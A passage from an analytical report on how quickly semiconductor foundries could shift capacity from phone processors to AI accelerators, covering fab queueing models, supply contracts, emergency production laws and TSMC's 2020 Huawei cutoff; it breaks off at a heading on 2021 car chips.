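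A foundry can therefore shorten the cycle by starting fewer wafers. Kalir and Rozen (2018) argued in *Optimizing Starts for Capacity, Velocity, and Output* that a new fab can produce more over a limited period, such as its first year, if it keeps starts somewhat below its bottleneck's capacity. The same reasoning may apply to a diversion. If accelerators take six months to reach servers, 10,000 starts a month deliver chips from 60,000 wafers in the first year. If 9,000 starts a month cut the delay to five months, they deliver chips from 63,000. The one-month saving is an assumption, and over two years the higher start rate would deliver more. A party that needs accelerators within the first year might still do better to leave some of the capacity freed from phone chips unused.

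### How a new mix moves the bottleneck

A fab's bottleneck depends on its products as well as its machines. For example, a hypothetical fab has two groups of machines, one for EUV printing and one for building the wiring layers, and each group can work 2,000 hours a week. Each lot of phone chips needs 10 hours of EUV and 9 hours of wiring. Each lot of accelerators needs 10 hours of EUV and 11 hours of wiring, because accelerators have more wiring layers. The fab starts 190 lots a week, and its managers want neither group to be busy more than 95% of the time.

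| Phone lots per week | Accelerator lots per week | EUV utilisation | Wiring utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0 | 95% | 85.5% |
| 95 | 95 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 190 | 95% | 104.5% |
| 0 | 172 | 86% | 94.6% |

The fab can replace the first 95 phone lots with accelerator lots one for one because the wiring machines have spare time. After that, wiring becomes a bottleneck too, and the fab must give up eleven phone lots for every nine further accelerator lots. A complete diversion turns 190 phone lots into about 172 accelerator lots, a loss that an estimate based only on EUV capacity would miss.

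Managers in a hurry might ignore the limit and start all 190 accelerator lots. Kingman's formula does not apply above 100% utilisation, because the queue never stops growing, but here it would grow slowly. The backlog at the wiring machines would increase by 90 hours of work a week and reach 2,340 hours after half a year, which is a little over a week's work for those machines. A party that cares only about the next twelve months could therefore tolerate a slight overload.

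The hours in the example are invented because foundries keep the real ones private. Products in the public models differ more than those in the example. One SMT2020 product has 44 mask layers and needs 68% more raw processing time than the other, which has 30. *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller model in which one product visits the lithography bottleneck six times, another four times and a third never. Phone chips and accelerators on the same node variant should be much more alike than these products.

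The hours a machine spends on each lot can also change with the product mix. A cluster tool has several chambers and can work on different lots at once. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) explains that the time the tool takes to process a lot depends partly on which other lots it is processing. A spreadsheet that multiplies lots by fixed hours will therefore miscalculate the workload of some machines.

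The closest case to a diversion in the simulation literature is Intel's Fab 18 in Israel, which phased out logic chips while increasing production of flash memory. Moti Klein and Adar Kalir of Intel simulated the entire factory during the change. According to Manda and Uzsoy (2018), in *Simulation Optimization for Planning Product Transitions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Facilities*, the simulation revealed potential bottlenecks that a static capacity calculation had missed, and managers could act on them in advance. Intel was also changing the manufacturing process, from 0.18-micron logic to 90nm flash, so the disruption was probably greater than in a switch between two 3nm chips.

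### Simulations of a change in products

Manda and Uzsoy modelled a fab replacing a mature product with a new one, lot for lot. They treated the whole production line as a single server, or one machine, and simulated ten quarters, starting at about 91% utilisation. The fab switched to the new product in equal steps and completed the changeover by the seventh quarter. Each lot took 80 minutes on average. The mature product caused a stoppage for engineering work about once every 50 lots, and the new one caused one every 10 lots at first. Stoppages averaged 800 minutes and became rarer as the fab gained experience.

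When the fab learned slowly, the average time per lot, including stoppages, was more than 25% higher in the seventh quarter than at the start. A 25% increase takes a 91% load to about 114%, so orders piled up. Faster learning made the simple swap much less harmful. In both cases, the best schedules built up a stock of the old product beforehand and started small quantities of the new one early, so that most of the learning happened before the main switch.

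How much of the 25% penalty applies to accelerators depends on the starting point. Under (a), the line already makes the accelerator and most of the learning is done, so little of the penalty should apply. Under (b) and especially (c), the penalty could be significant. A party that kept a small accelerator run going on the line would avoid much of it.

Other studies looked at sudden increases in one product. Dümmler (2000), in *Analysis of the nonstationary behavior of a wafer fab*, simulated short surges in wafer starts in a model of an existing fab, and found that recovery depended heavily on the rule for choosing which lot to process next. Völker, Mönch and Uzsoy (2022), in *Impact of Production Planning Approaches on Wafer Fab Performance*, extended this work with a model of more than 200 machines and two products, loaded to 90% at the bottleneck. They raised demand for one product for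 several weeks and compared ways of planning wafer starts. Costs and profits were better when the plan allowed for longer queues at higher loads than when it assumed fixed cycle times. A government order to start as many accelerator wafers as possible would be the worse kind of plan, because it would ignore those longer queues.

IBM's disk-drive head plant in San Jose gives some idea of how much control methods matter. The plant, which also processed wafers, slowed down as it took on more products in the early 1990s. It introduced a new production control system in June 1992, and cycle time had halved by the end of that year, according to *Reducing Cycle Time at an IBM Wafer Fabrication Facility*. A modern foundry has probably made most of the easy improvements already, so a similar gain is unlikely.

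### What priority can and cannot do

A foundry could also keep the same product mix and move accelerators to the front of every queue as hot lots. In the queueing model of one machine with two priority classes and random timing, a hot lot waits on average ρτ/(1 − hρ), where h is the share of lots that are hot. An ordinary lot waits 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. For the one-hour machine at 97% utilisation, the waits in hours are as follows.

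| Share of lots that are hot | Average wait, hot lots | Average wait, ordinary lots |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 34 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 46 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 77 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 255 |
| 100% | 32 | – |

The average wait over all lots is 32 hours in every row, because priority adds no capacity and only moves waiting time from one group of lots to another. When every lot is hot, the wait is the same as with no priority. At 60% hot, which is close to the AI share of 3nm output that Chiam and colleagues expect for 2026, accelerators would still wait far less than without priority, while phone chips would wait more than twice as long as without it. The benefit to accelerators shrinks quickly once diversion pushes the AI share towards 90% and above.

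More realistic simulations show a similar pattern with smaller gains. In *A Study on the Impact of Lot Priorities on Cycle Times*, Wartelle, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues (2023) simulated a group of 20 machines in an STMicroelectronics fab in France, using two weeks of arrivals. They raised the share of hot (priority) lots from 0 to 100% in one-point steps, with 100 runs at each step. Below a 10% share, hot lots moved more than three times as fast as they would without priority, and ordinary lots slowed by less than 10%. The slowdown reached 20% at a hot share of about 27%. Hot lots stayed at least twice as fast as without priority up to a share of about 75%. The real fab has a better method of assigning lots to machines than the model, and its waits are about 70% shorter, so priority would help less there.

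Neuner and colleagues tested a scaled-down fab with eleven work centres in which 0, 20 or 40% of lots were "hot", meaning they had priority. The times on the factory floor given here come from applying Little's law to one of their reported costs, which is proportional to work in progress. With the bottleneck at 95% utilisation and 20% of lots hot, priority cut the hot lots' time by about 64% and lengthened the ordinary lots' time by 16%. With 40% hot, it cut the hot lots' time by 61% and lengthened the ordinary lots' time by 41%. Total work in progress barely changed in either case. Priority lowered overall costs in every comparison except at 95% utilisation with 40% hot lots, where the savings on hot lots no longer clearly exceeded the cost of delaying the rest. A party to a broken compute cap might not care about late phone chips, and would then accept a much higher share of hot lots than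 a commercial foundry would.

Priority is most useful for the trial wafers in a careful start. In SMT2020, where 2.5% of lots were hot, the fastest hot lots took little more than their raw processing time. If the normal time in a 3nm fab were also 2.63 times the raw time, trial wafers could take five to seven weeks instead of three to four months. That would save about two months under (b) or (c).

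### What the models leave out

Public models differ from TSMC's fabs. The longest route in SMT2020's high-volume model has 44 mask layers, about half the number assumed for a 3nm chip. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) compared SMT2020 with data from a real fab. Both had over 1,000 machines, but the real fab made more than ten times as many products. The loads also depend partly on researchers' choices. For example, *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) raised wafer arrivals in the ten-product version by 25% to bring out bottlenecks. Ratios such as 2.63 are therefore better treated as plausible values than as measurements of a leading-edge line.

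Some omissions from these models make diversion look easier than it is. Certain steps must follow each other within a few hours or the wafer degrades, and long queues make those deadlines harder to meet. SMT2020 includes such limits, but Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues (2020) noted that their effect on a whole fab is hard to quantify. Hassoun and colleagues also left out scrapped wafers. Manda and Uzsoy ignored yield learning, the rise in the share of working dies as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. Yield learning would matter greatly for an accelerator new to the line. They also kept the average length of stoppages constant, as if engineers were always free to deal with them. A foundry that moved several accelerators to new lines at once could run short of experienced staff.

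Other omissions work in the opposite direction. A government could cancel dozens of minor products, which would reduce changeovers and simplify scheduling, or it could tell the fab to ignore delivery dates for phone chips. Whoever controls the foundry could also forecast the effects better than outsiders, since chip companies build detailed simulations of their own factories and could test a diversion plan before starting the first wafer.

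## Contracts, company filings and law on who can take capacity from whom

Accelerators could be in servers five to seven months after a foundry cuts phone wafers, if it is free to cut them. The foundry has little idle capacity to use instead. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC's 3nm lines have run near or above 100% of planned capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. The foundry therefore has to take nearly every extra accelerator wafer from a customer that was expecting it.

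### How customers reserve capacity

A reservation starts with the customer's forecast of how many wafers it will need on each node. The foundry uses these forecasts to decide what to build, but they usually don't bind either side. Apple's forecasts reach unusually far ahead. By the early 2020s, TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance, according to *Apple-TSMC*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026).

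The binding purchase order comes much later. TSMC has long told American investors in its annual reports that customers generally don't order far in advance, so it carries little backlog. Cancelling an order can also be fairly cheap. Qualcomm has said in its annual reports that its foundries generally let it cancel if it pays the costs incurred so far and, in some cases, a fee for unused capacity.

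Customers that want more certainty pay in advance. TSMC has recorded payments to hold capacity in its accounts as "temporary receipts from customers", which it refunds or deducts from later bills once the customer has met the terms. Nvidia has told investors that it pays deposits and premiums and places non-cancellable orders earlier than it used to. Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the American securities regulator, discloses prepayments under long-term agreements to secure components, but does not name the suppliers or the components.

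Prepayments often fund capacity that doesn't exist yet. In October 2026 Nvidia announced prepayments to three makers of the circuit substrates that sit under accelerators, according to *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. The money should raise their capacity to 2.5 times its current level within three years. One of them, Unimicron, expects to start using its new capacity in the second quarter of 2027 and to fill it by mid-2028. Deals like these would do little for a party that needs accelerators within a year, but a deal signed two years before a breakout could matter a lot.

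The strongest form of reservation is a multi-year agreement with minimum volumes. The clearest public example, which involves older chips, is AMD's 2021 agreement to buy about $2.1 billion of wafers from the foundry GlobalFoundries between 2022 and 2025. GlobalFoundries promised a minimum capacity each year, and AMD promised to pay part of the difference if it bought less than its target. A foundry that gives capacity reserved this way to someone else breaks a specific promise, which it would not do if the customer had only a forecast.

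TSMC's largest commitment to Apple seems to have depended more on trust than on minimum volumes. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC spent $10 billion from 2013 on 20nm capacity for Apple. Yet Samsung won more than 60% of Apple's business on the next generation of chips in 2015, so any contract that guaranteed TSMC's share did not cover that generation.

The foundry decides who gets any capacity that its contracts leave open. TSMC has used that discretion to protect Apple. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, even at lower prices. TSMC also reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. A purely commercial diversion would therefore require TSMC to reverse a policy it has kept during the greatest shortage in its history.

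### What purchase obligations reveal

Apple publishes how much it has committed to pay its suppliers, which it calls manufacturing purchase obligations. The figures for 2022 come from its *2022 Form 10-K* (2022), those for 2025 from its 2025 annual report, and those for June 2026 from its quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026). The September 2026 figures come from *What Does Apple Do?* (Sean, 2026), a reading of the latest annual report.

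| Date | Total, $ billion | Due within 12 months, $ billion | Due later, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 71.1 | 68.4 | 2.7 |
| September 2025 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 0.8 |
| June 2026 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 0.8 |
| September 2026 | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |

Kundojjala and colleagues write that these obligations grew from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022. The 2022 figure matches Apple's own. They use the growth to show how Apple came to fund TSMC's expansion, but it is weak evidence for that because the obligations cover every kind of component as well as assembly. The total also fell by a fifth between 2022 and 2025, while TSMC's business with Apple remained very large according to the same analysts' figures.

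None of these filings separates wafers from screens, cameras or memory, but Apple's spending at TSMC can be used to estimate an upper limit on wafers' share of its obligations. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025. If Apple had committed to a full year of such purchases in September 2025, they would have made up 43% of its obligations. The true share was probably much lower, because firm orders rarely cover a whole year. TSMC is only one of Apple's chip suppliers, and TechInsights' *Apple's Chip Strategy Shift* puts Apple's total chip spending at over $80 billion a year.

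The jump in Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations in the autumn of 2026 mostly concerns memory. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, linked it to efforts to lock in memory supply, according to *Apple boosts manufacturing purchase obligations by $33 billion to secure memory supply* (MacDailyNews, 2026). The increase in that quarter was larger than Apple's entire TSMC bill for 2025, so wafers are unlikely to explain much of it. Apple's component inventory also rose from $2.1 billion to $10.4 billion over the year, according to *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That inventory may also be mostly memory, in which case it would not help Apple much if its processors stopped arriving.

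Between 92% and 99% of the obligations in the table fell due within twelve months, so a foundry could probably free most of its phone capacity within about a year by declining new orders, even if it honoured every existing commitment. In 2022 Apple described the obligations as "primarily noncancelable" and wrote that the demand information it gave assemblers typically covered up to 150 days. Its 2025 and 2026 reports omit both details from the same passage.

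Comparable figures for other companies have the same weakness. Nvidia's commitments for inventory, supply and capacity were $50.3 billion in October 2025, close to Apple's total a month earlier, but they too combined wafers with memory and packaging. Samsung disclosed even less when it announced a contract worth about $16.5 billion in July 2025. It gave the 2033 end date in its filing but withheld the customer's name. Elon Musk then revealed that the customer was Tesla and that Samsung's new Texas fab would make the chips.

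Company filings are good evidence that customers have made large, short-term commitments to TSMC, but the terms that matter most for diversion are confidential. These include how many wafers TSMC has promised Apple on each node, what it would owe for a shortfall, and whether a government order would excuse one. Even when US rules require a company to publish a supply contract, it can usually redact prices and volumes.

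Apple warned investors in July 2026 of shortages that included advanced semiconductors, and said it might be unable to renew its supply agreements on similar terms, or at all.

### What stops a foundry from cutting a phone customer

A wafer is worth far more to the phone maker than the foundry charges for it. Kundojjala and colleagues put Apple's demand at 130,000 wafers a month in 2025. At $24 billion a year, that is about $15,400 per wafer. This average includes older nodes and phone-chip packaging, so $20,000 is a reasonable assumption for a 3nm wafer. The table compares what one such wafer earns for the company that sells the finished product. The die counts are the earlier geometric estimates, and Apple's margin is the 40% it reported on products in the June 2026 quarter. The other inputs are assumptions.

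| | Phone wafer | Accelerator wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 640 | 65 |
| Working dies (assumed yield) | 576 (90%) | 39 (60%) |
| Finished products | 576 phones | 19.5 two-die accelerators |
| Sales (assumed price) | $518,000 ($900 each) | $683,000 ($35,000 each) |
| Gross profit | $207,000 (40%) | $512,000 (75%, assumed) |

On these numbers, an accelerator wafer generates about two and a half times as much gross profit as a phone wafer. Nvidia could afford to outbid Apple, but Apple would lose so much that it would not give up the wafer cheaply. TSMC gains much less from the switch because it sells a 3nm wafer either way, though it may charge Nvidia more and it earns extra from CoWoS. Customers that want the capacity therefore have to offer TSMC a share of their profit, through higher prices or prepayments.

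The same arithmetic gives a sense of the possible damages. If TSMC diverted 10,000 wafer starts a month for a year, Apple would lose the processors for 69 million phones. Those phones represent about $62 billion in sales and $25 billion in gross profit, compared with $2.4 billion for the wafers. Apple could reduce the loss by selling more older models, and wafers already in production would supply it for the first three or four months.

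TSMC's contracts would determine whether it owed $2 billion or $25 billion. Taiwan's Civil Code counts lost profit as part of damages unless the law or the contract provides otherwise, and American commercial law also lets a buyer claim many of its foreseeable losses. Suppliers therefore commonly exclude lost profits or limit their liability to the price of the goods. TSMC probably does the same, since a single bad batch could otherwise expose it to claims far larger than its revenue from the order.

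A lawsuit would do little to stop a diversion. A court might take years to award damages, while the first accelerators would reach servers within seven months. An injunction could work faster. American law lets a judge order delivery of goods that the buyer can't replace, and a processor that only TSMC can make fits that description. But Apple would need a court with power over the fab, and a foundry with its own government's support might not obey a foreign court.

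American law also has a default rule for shortages. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, an unforeseen event or compliance with a government order can excuse a seller from full delivery. If the seller can still make some of the goods, it must divide them fairly and reasonably among its customers. The rule does not excuse a foundry for favouring a richer customer, but following a government order is a good defence.

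Lost future business may deter a foundry more than damages do. Apple made up about 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Kundojjala and colleagues expect AI chips to push Apple's share of 2nm down to 48%, and then expect Apple to take 67% of A14, a later node. If TSMC diverted Apple's capacity, it would risk losing one of the two customers able to fund its future fabs. But Apple's threat to leave is only partly credible. The same analysts estimate that moving to another foundry would cost Apple $2 billion to $5 billion in redesign and testing, and leave it with inferior products for two to three years. Its most realistic option would be to have Intel make its simpler laptop processors, and a fifth of those wafers would bring Intel only about $630 million.

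If a foundry dropped Apple for a higher bidder, other customers such as AMD and Google would see that it could do the same to them. They would demand stricter contracts or divide their orders among several foundries. This could do TSMC more harm than any other consequence of the diversion, because it has built its business on not competing with its customers and on treating them as partners. A government could largely prevent this damage by publicly ordering the diversion, because customers would then blame the state.

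### When the customer gives up its wafers

None of these obstacles applies if the phone maker agrees. It probably can't sell its reserved capacity, since supply contracts commonly forbid transfers without the supplier's consent. But it can cut its orders in return for payment, so the foundry can start accelerator wafers instead. Based on the profits in the table, any payment between $207,000 and $512,000 per wafer would leave both sides better off, though a phone maker would also want compensation for lost market share.

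A phone maker may also give up wafers because it expects to sell fewer phones, as several did during the memory shortage of 2026. The foundry can then reassign them without breaking a promise. Cutting a forecast before placing the purchase order costs the phone maker almost nothing, and the foundry learns of the cut months before it would have started the wafers.

Capacity is simplest to divert when one company works on both consumer chips and AI accelerators. AMD sells PC processors and accelerators, and MediaTek designs phone processors and helps Google with its TPUs. Either can ask TSMC to start more wafers for one product and fewer for the other. Samsung makes its own phone processors in its own fabs, so it could make the switch itself. If it cut phone processors to make accelerators for Tesla, the main objection would come from its own phone division.

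In March 2026, Nvidia redirected TSMC capacity from its older H200 accelerator to its newer Vera Rubin chips after regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China, according to CNAS. The H200 uses a process from the 5nm family and Rubin uses 3nm, so TSMC could not have swapped the wafers one for one. The freed capacity was probably packaging, or tools that TSMC could convert. The case shows how easily a company can rearrange its own orders, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a fab can change what it produces.

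### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

The American government doesn't need the phone maker's consent to divert wafers made in the United States. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of all others. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy, space, emergency preparation and critical infrastructure. A military data centre would easily qualify, though a commercial one might be harder to justify legally.

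The tool is called a rated order, and it would work as follows for accelerators.

1. An authorised agency, such as the Department of Defense, orders servers and marks the order with a rating and a required delivery date. A DO rating outranks every ordinary order. A DX rating, for the most urgent programmes, also outranks DO.
2. The server maker passes the rating on to Nvidia, which passes it on to the American fab. Each company in the chain must use rated orders for the parts it needs.
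3. The fab normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It can't refuse because ordinary customers have already booked the capacity. If it can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can.
4. The fab reschedules its other work, though only as far as the rated order requires.

The Commerce Department, which runs the system, can also issue a set-aside, which requires a company to hold capacity free for rated orders that have not yet arrived. For a fab, this could mean leaving wafer starts meant for phone chips unused from a given date. But a company may reject a rated order for something it does not supply. That would probably protect a foundry from having to make an accelerator that its process can't produce, so the power is most useful at starting points (a) and (b).

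A displaced phone maker would struggle to win compensation in an American court. Section 707 of the Act protects companies from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order. In the closest precedent, Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering about 90 jets late during the Vietnam War, when military work had taken priority, and a jury awarded it some $24.5 million. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976, holding that the manufacturer could be excused even where officials had applied pressure informally rather than through a rated order.

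Congress has to keep renewing the power to issue these orders. Its 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, and the power has depended on further extensions since then. Section 707 is permanent. If the rest of the Act lapsed, an older law would still let the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refused. Congress could also restore the full Act quickly in a crisis, so an expiry date does little to prevent its use.

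Geography limits the Act much more. A rated order binds TSMC's fabs in Arizona, Samsung's in Texas and Intel's in several states, whoever owns them. But Kundojjala and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Arizona made under 5% of TSMC's leading-edge output. The site's first fab makes 4nm chips, so a rated order there could increase production of Nvidia's Blackwell, but not of Rubin. Most of the world's CoWoS lines are in Taiwan, and most HBM comes from South Korea, so accelerators made from American wafers may still need foreign packaging and memory.

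The Act can't compel a fab in Taiwan. The United States has security-of-supply arrangements with allies including South Korea, under which each side asks its companies to give priority to the other's defence orders. These arrangements depend largely on voluntary cooperation, and Taiwan is not part of them. American export rules can restrict foundries abroad, and in 2020 they ended TSMC's supply to Huawei. They can free capacity by forbidding a foundry to serve a customer, but they can't force the foundry to use that capacity for accelerators.

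### The powers of Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan appears to have no close peacetime counterpart to the rated order. Its strongest power is the emergency decree, which the president can issue with the cabinet's approval to avert an imminent danger to national security or deal with a serious economic crisis. The president must submit the decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature refuses to ratify it. Under the All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act, ministries survey factories and plan their wartime use, then carry out the plans if the president declares mobilisation. Separate legislation lets the military requisition property in return for compensation.

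Lawmakers designed these powers for war or disaster, and using them to break an AI agreement would stretch them beyond that purpose. The government might not need them, because a state fund owns about 6% of TSMC and has a board seat, and the company depends on the state for land, water and electricity. A private request from the president would be hard to refuse. But it would leave TSMC without a clear legal defence against Apple, so the company would probably ask for a formal order.

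South Korea has a more practical peacetime power in its Price Stabilization Act, which lets the government direct the production and sale of goods for up to five months when prices rise sharply and supplies run short. In 2020 the government used it on face masks, first requiring manufacturers to send half their output to public sellers and then, about a week later, 80%. The law is meant to protect everyday supplies, so applying it to accelerators would invite a legal challenge. In a grave crisis the president can also issue economic orders with the force of law, which the National Assembly must later approve.

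These powers would give the South Korean government control of Samsung's Korean fabs and most HBM. The Taiwanese government could control most leading-edge wafers and CoWoS packaging. Neither country could produce large numbers of accelerators without the other, unless it had stockpiled what it lacked.

The European Union's 2023 Chips Act lets the European Commission issue priority-rated orders to certain plants in a declared shortage, mainly those with official status or public funding. These orders override private contracts. Europe has so little leading-edge production that they would hardly affect the number of accelerators.

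### Delay or compensation

One view is that contracts would slow a diversion by several quarters. The evidence comes from ordinary business, where TSMC refused extra capacity to customers that were probably willing to pay more, and CNAS reports that its 2nm capacity is booked through 2028. If a foundry waits for phone orders to run out before reassigning the wafers, the change would take most of a year, judging by how soon Apple's obligations fall due. A reasonable estimate is two to four quarters if nobody forces the diversion and no phone maker agrees to it. The accelerators would then take another five to seven months.

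The opposing view is that under state pressure contracts determine only who pays. A government that controls the fab can give its order in a day, and the rated-order system gives the foundry two or three weeks to respond. The Eastern Air Lines case suggests that the displaced customer may bear the loss. A government could also choose to cover that loss. Full compensation for diverting 10,000 wafers a month for a year would be about $25 billion on the assumptions above, less than half of the $61 billion gross profit the accelerators would earn if packaging and memory were available for all of them.

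The second view is more convincing where the state that wants the accelerators also governs the fab. Contracts could still affect whose wafers the state diverts, because it would be easier to take capacity from a company with weak terms, or one that also makes accelerators, than from Apple. But legal disputes would add weeks at most to the five to seven months of starting point (a), and possibly nothing to (b), where the foundry could make duplicate masks while the disputes continued.

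Contracts matter more when the US and Taiwanese governments disagree. If the US wanted Taiwanese wafers and Taiwan was reluctant, TSMC could cite its obligations to Apple as a reason to refuse, and no American order could override them. Any delay would then depend on negotiations between the two governments.

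## Two earlier reallocations, Huawei in 2020 and car chips in 2021

Governments have twice led TSMC to reallocate wafers at short notice. In 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei, one of TSMC's largest customers. In 2021 several governments pressed TSMC to make more chips for cars. Neither case involved accelerators, but they give some idea of how quickly a foundry can move capacity from one customer to another.

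### The Huawei cutoff

Huawei designed its own phone and network chips, and TSMC made the most advanced of them. On 15 May 2020, the US Commerce Department extended its export rules so that foreign foundries using American technology needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. The rules allowed a 120-day grace period, according to Gizchina's *TSMC confirms that it has not received orders from Huawei* (2020). In July, TSMC said on its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that it had accepted no new Huawei orders and started no new Huawei wafers since 15 May, and that it planned to ship no wafers to Huawei after 14 September.

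Under the cutoff, TSMC could therefore give Huawei's wafer starts to other customers at once. It kept processing Huawei wafers already in the fab for up to four months, which was long enough to finish most of them instead of scrapping them.

AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* mentioned speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders to get ahead of the ban. Huawei must have placed any such orders before 15 May, because TSMC took no new ones during the grace period. TSMC's accounts are consistent with a rush. Its 2020 annual report lists an unnamed Customer B, who paid it NT$152.9 billion in 2019 (14% of revenue) and NT$167.4 billion in 2020 (12%). Customer B is almost certainly Huawei, which Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) describes as TSMC's second-largest customer. If so, Huawei spent more in eight and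 a half months of 2020 than in all of 2019, and its average monthly spending rose by about 55%. Some of that increase may reflect newer, more expensive wafers.

A phone maker that expected a diversion could do the same. Its early orders would fill the line with phone wafers just before the foundry wanted the capacity for accelerators.

### Did TSMC's output dip?

If TSMC had left Huawei's wafer starts unused from 15 May, its output would have fallen three to four months later. The fourth quarter of 2020 was also the first without any Huawei shipments, so it is the most useful quarter to examine. The third-quarter figures below come from TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), and the fourth-quarter figures from TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021). The last row comes from BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q1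 FY2021 Earnings Call* (2021), except for the revenue, which is calculated from the growth rate.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | 5nm share of wafer revenue | Utilisation, as TSMC described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | 10.4 | 53.0% | – | High |
| Q3 2020 | 12.1 | 53.4% | 8% | Very high at almost all nodes |
| Q4 2020 | 12.7 | 54.0% | 20% | Extremely high |
| Q1 2021 | 12.9 | 52.4% | 14% | Relatively lower |

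TSMC's total revenue never fell. In July 2020 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, warned that some short-term impact was inevitable, but on the same call TSMC forecast that revenue would grow by more than 20% that year. It raised the forecast to about 30% in October, and revenue grew by 31.4%.

Utilisation slipped in early 2021, though probably not by much. Huang told analysts that a one-point change in utilisation moves gross margin by about 0.4 points, as does a 1% change in the Taiwan dollar. The currency rose by about 1.7% between the last two quarters in the table, which would explain 0.7 points of the 1.6-point fall in margin. If lower utilisation caused the rest, utilisation fell by a little over two percentage points, from a level that Huang had already called abnormal. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expects Chip Shortages Into 2022, Ups CapEx to $30 Billion* (2021) reported that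 TSMC was still running at over 100% utilisation that quarter.

Revenue is a weaker test than utilisation because TSMC was also adding capacity. It shipped 12.4 million wafers in 2020, 23% more than the year before, according to its annual report. Customer B spent about $1.7 billion in the third quarter and nothing in the fourth, if its purchases were spread evenly up to mid-September. Between those two quarters, TSMC's revenue from 5nm, which was new that year, grew by about $1.6 billion. This growth could have hidden unused capacity at older nodes.

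Revenue from the older nodes fell by about 13% at 7nm and 24% at 16nm between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, estimated by applying TSMC's node shares to its total revenue. These figures are approximate because total revenue also includes some packaging and masks. Huawei's departure is one possible cause, but Apple was also moving its newest phone processors from 7nm to 5nm that autumn, and some wafers that TSMC processed in the fourth quarter did not ship until the next. Based on TSMC (2021), 7nm revenue was within about 3% of its pre-cutoff level by the second quarter of 2021. If Huawei did leave a gap at 7nm, other customers had filled most of it within about six months.

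There may also have been a gap at 5nm. In July 2020 TSMC expected the node to account for about 8% of wafer revenue that year, down from an earlier forecast of 10%. It said the pandemic had delayed tool deliveries. An analyst asked whether the loss of Huawei was responsible, but Huang's reply left this unclear.

### Who took Huawei's place

When an analyst asked in July 2020, Wei declined to explain how TSMC refilled the lines, calling it company strategy. The likely answer has to be inferred from changes in the company's sales.

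TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose by 13% in the fourth quarter, to 51% of the total, although it had just lost one of its biggest phone customers. Its revenue from high-performance computing fell by 14%. Customer A, almost certainly Apple, spent 36% more in 2020 than in 2019. Apple launched its first 5nm phone processor in autumn 2020, so it probably took much of the 5nm capacity that Huawei would have used. The most likely candidates to have taken Huawei's 7nm capacity are AMD, MediaTek and Qualcomm, which all had 7nm chips in production already.

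Timing also makes it unlikely that new designs filled the gap. A company that began porting a chip to TSMC in May 2020 would normally have needed at least a year to reach volume production, but TSMC's lines were very full by the autumn. So nearly all the replacement wafers must have carried designs that were already in production or close to it, which is starting point (a) or very near it.

On the same assumption about Customer B, other customers spent about 18% more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Analysts put China at 23% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter and at a mid-single-digit percentage after the cutoff, which implies that customers outside China increased their spending by even more, about 25% in one quarter. New 5nm capacity supplied part of this growth, so the amount of capacity reallocated was smaller than the increase.

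Huawei's exit created some of the demand that replaced its orders. On the October call, an analyst described rival phone makers buying aggressively because they expected Huawei to disappear from the market. Other customers were stockpiling because they feared pandemic disruption, and working from home was raising computer sales. A foundry that lost a large customer in a weaker market might have had idle machines for much longer.

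Demand would be less of a problem in a breakout, because the government ordering the accelerators would also want to buy them. The Huawei case is therefore more useful as evidence about supply. It suggests that a foundry can replace a customer worth 12–14% of its revenue without obviously disrupting its fabs, as long as the replacement chips resemble the old ones.

TSMC also reallocated the capacity without auctioning it. Wei said in October 2020 that the company would not use the shortage to raise wafer prices. Three months later, he told an analyst that TSMC did not usually sign contracts guaranteeing future orders. Prepayments and longer commitments have become more important since then, so a similar reallocation might involve more negotiation today.

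The cutoff initially still let Huawei use TSMC's capacity indirectly. In July Wei noted that the rules allowed Huawei to buy general-purpose chips, which companies such as MediaTek could have ordered from TSMC. The United States tightened its controls again in August. A government that excludes a customer to free wafers would need to watch for that customer buying through others.

### Car chips in 2021

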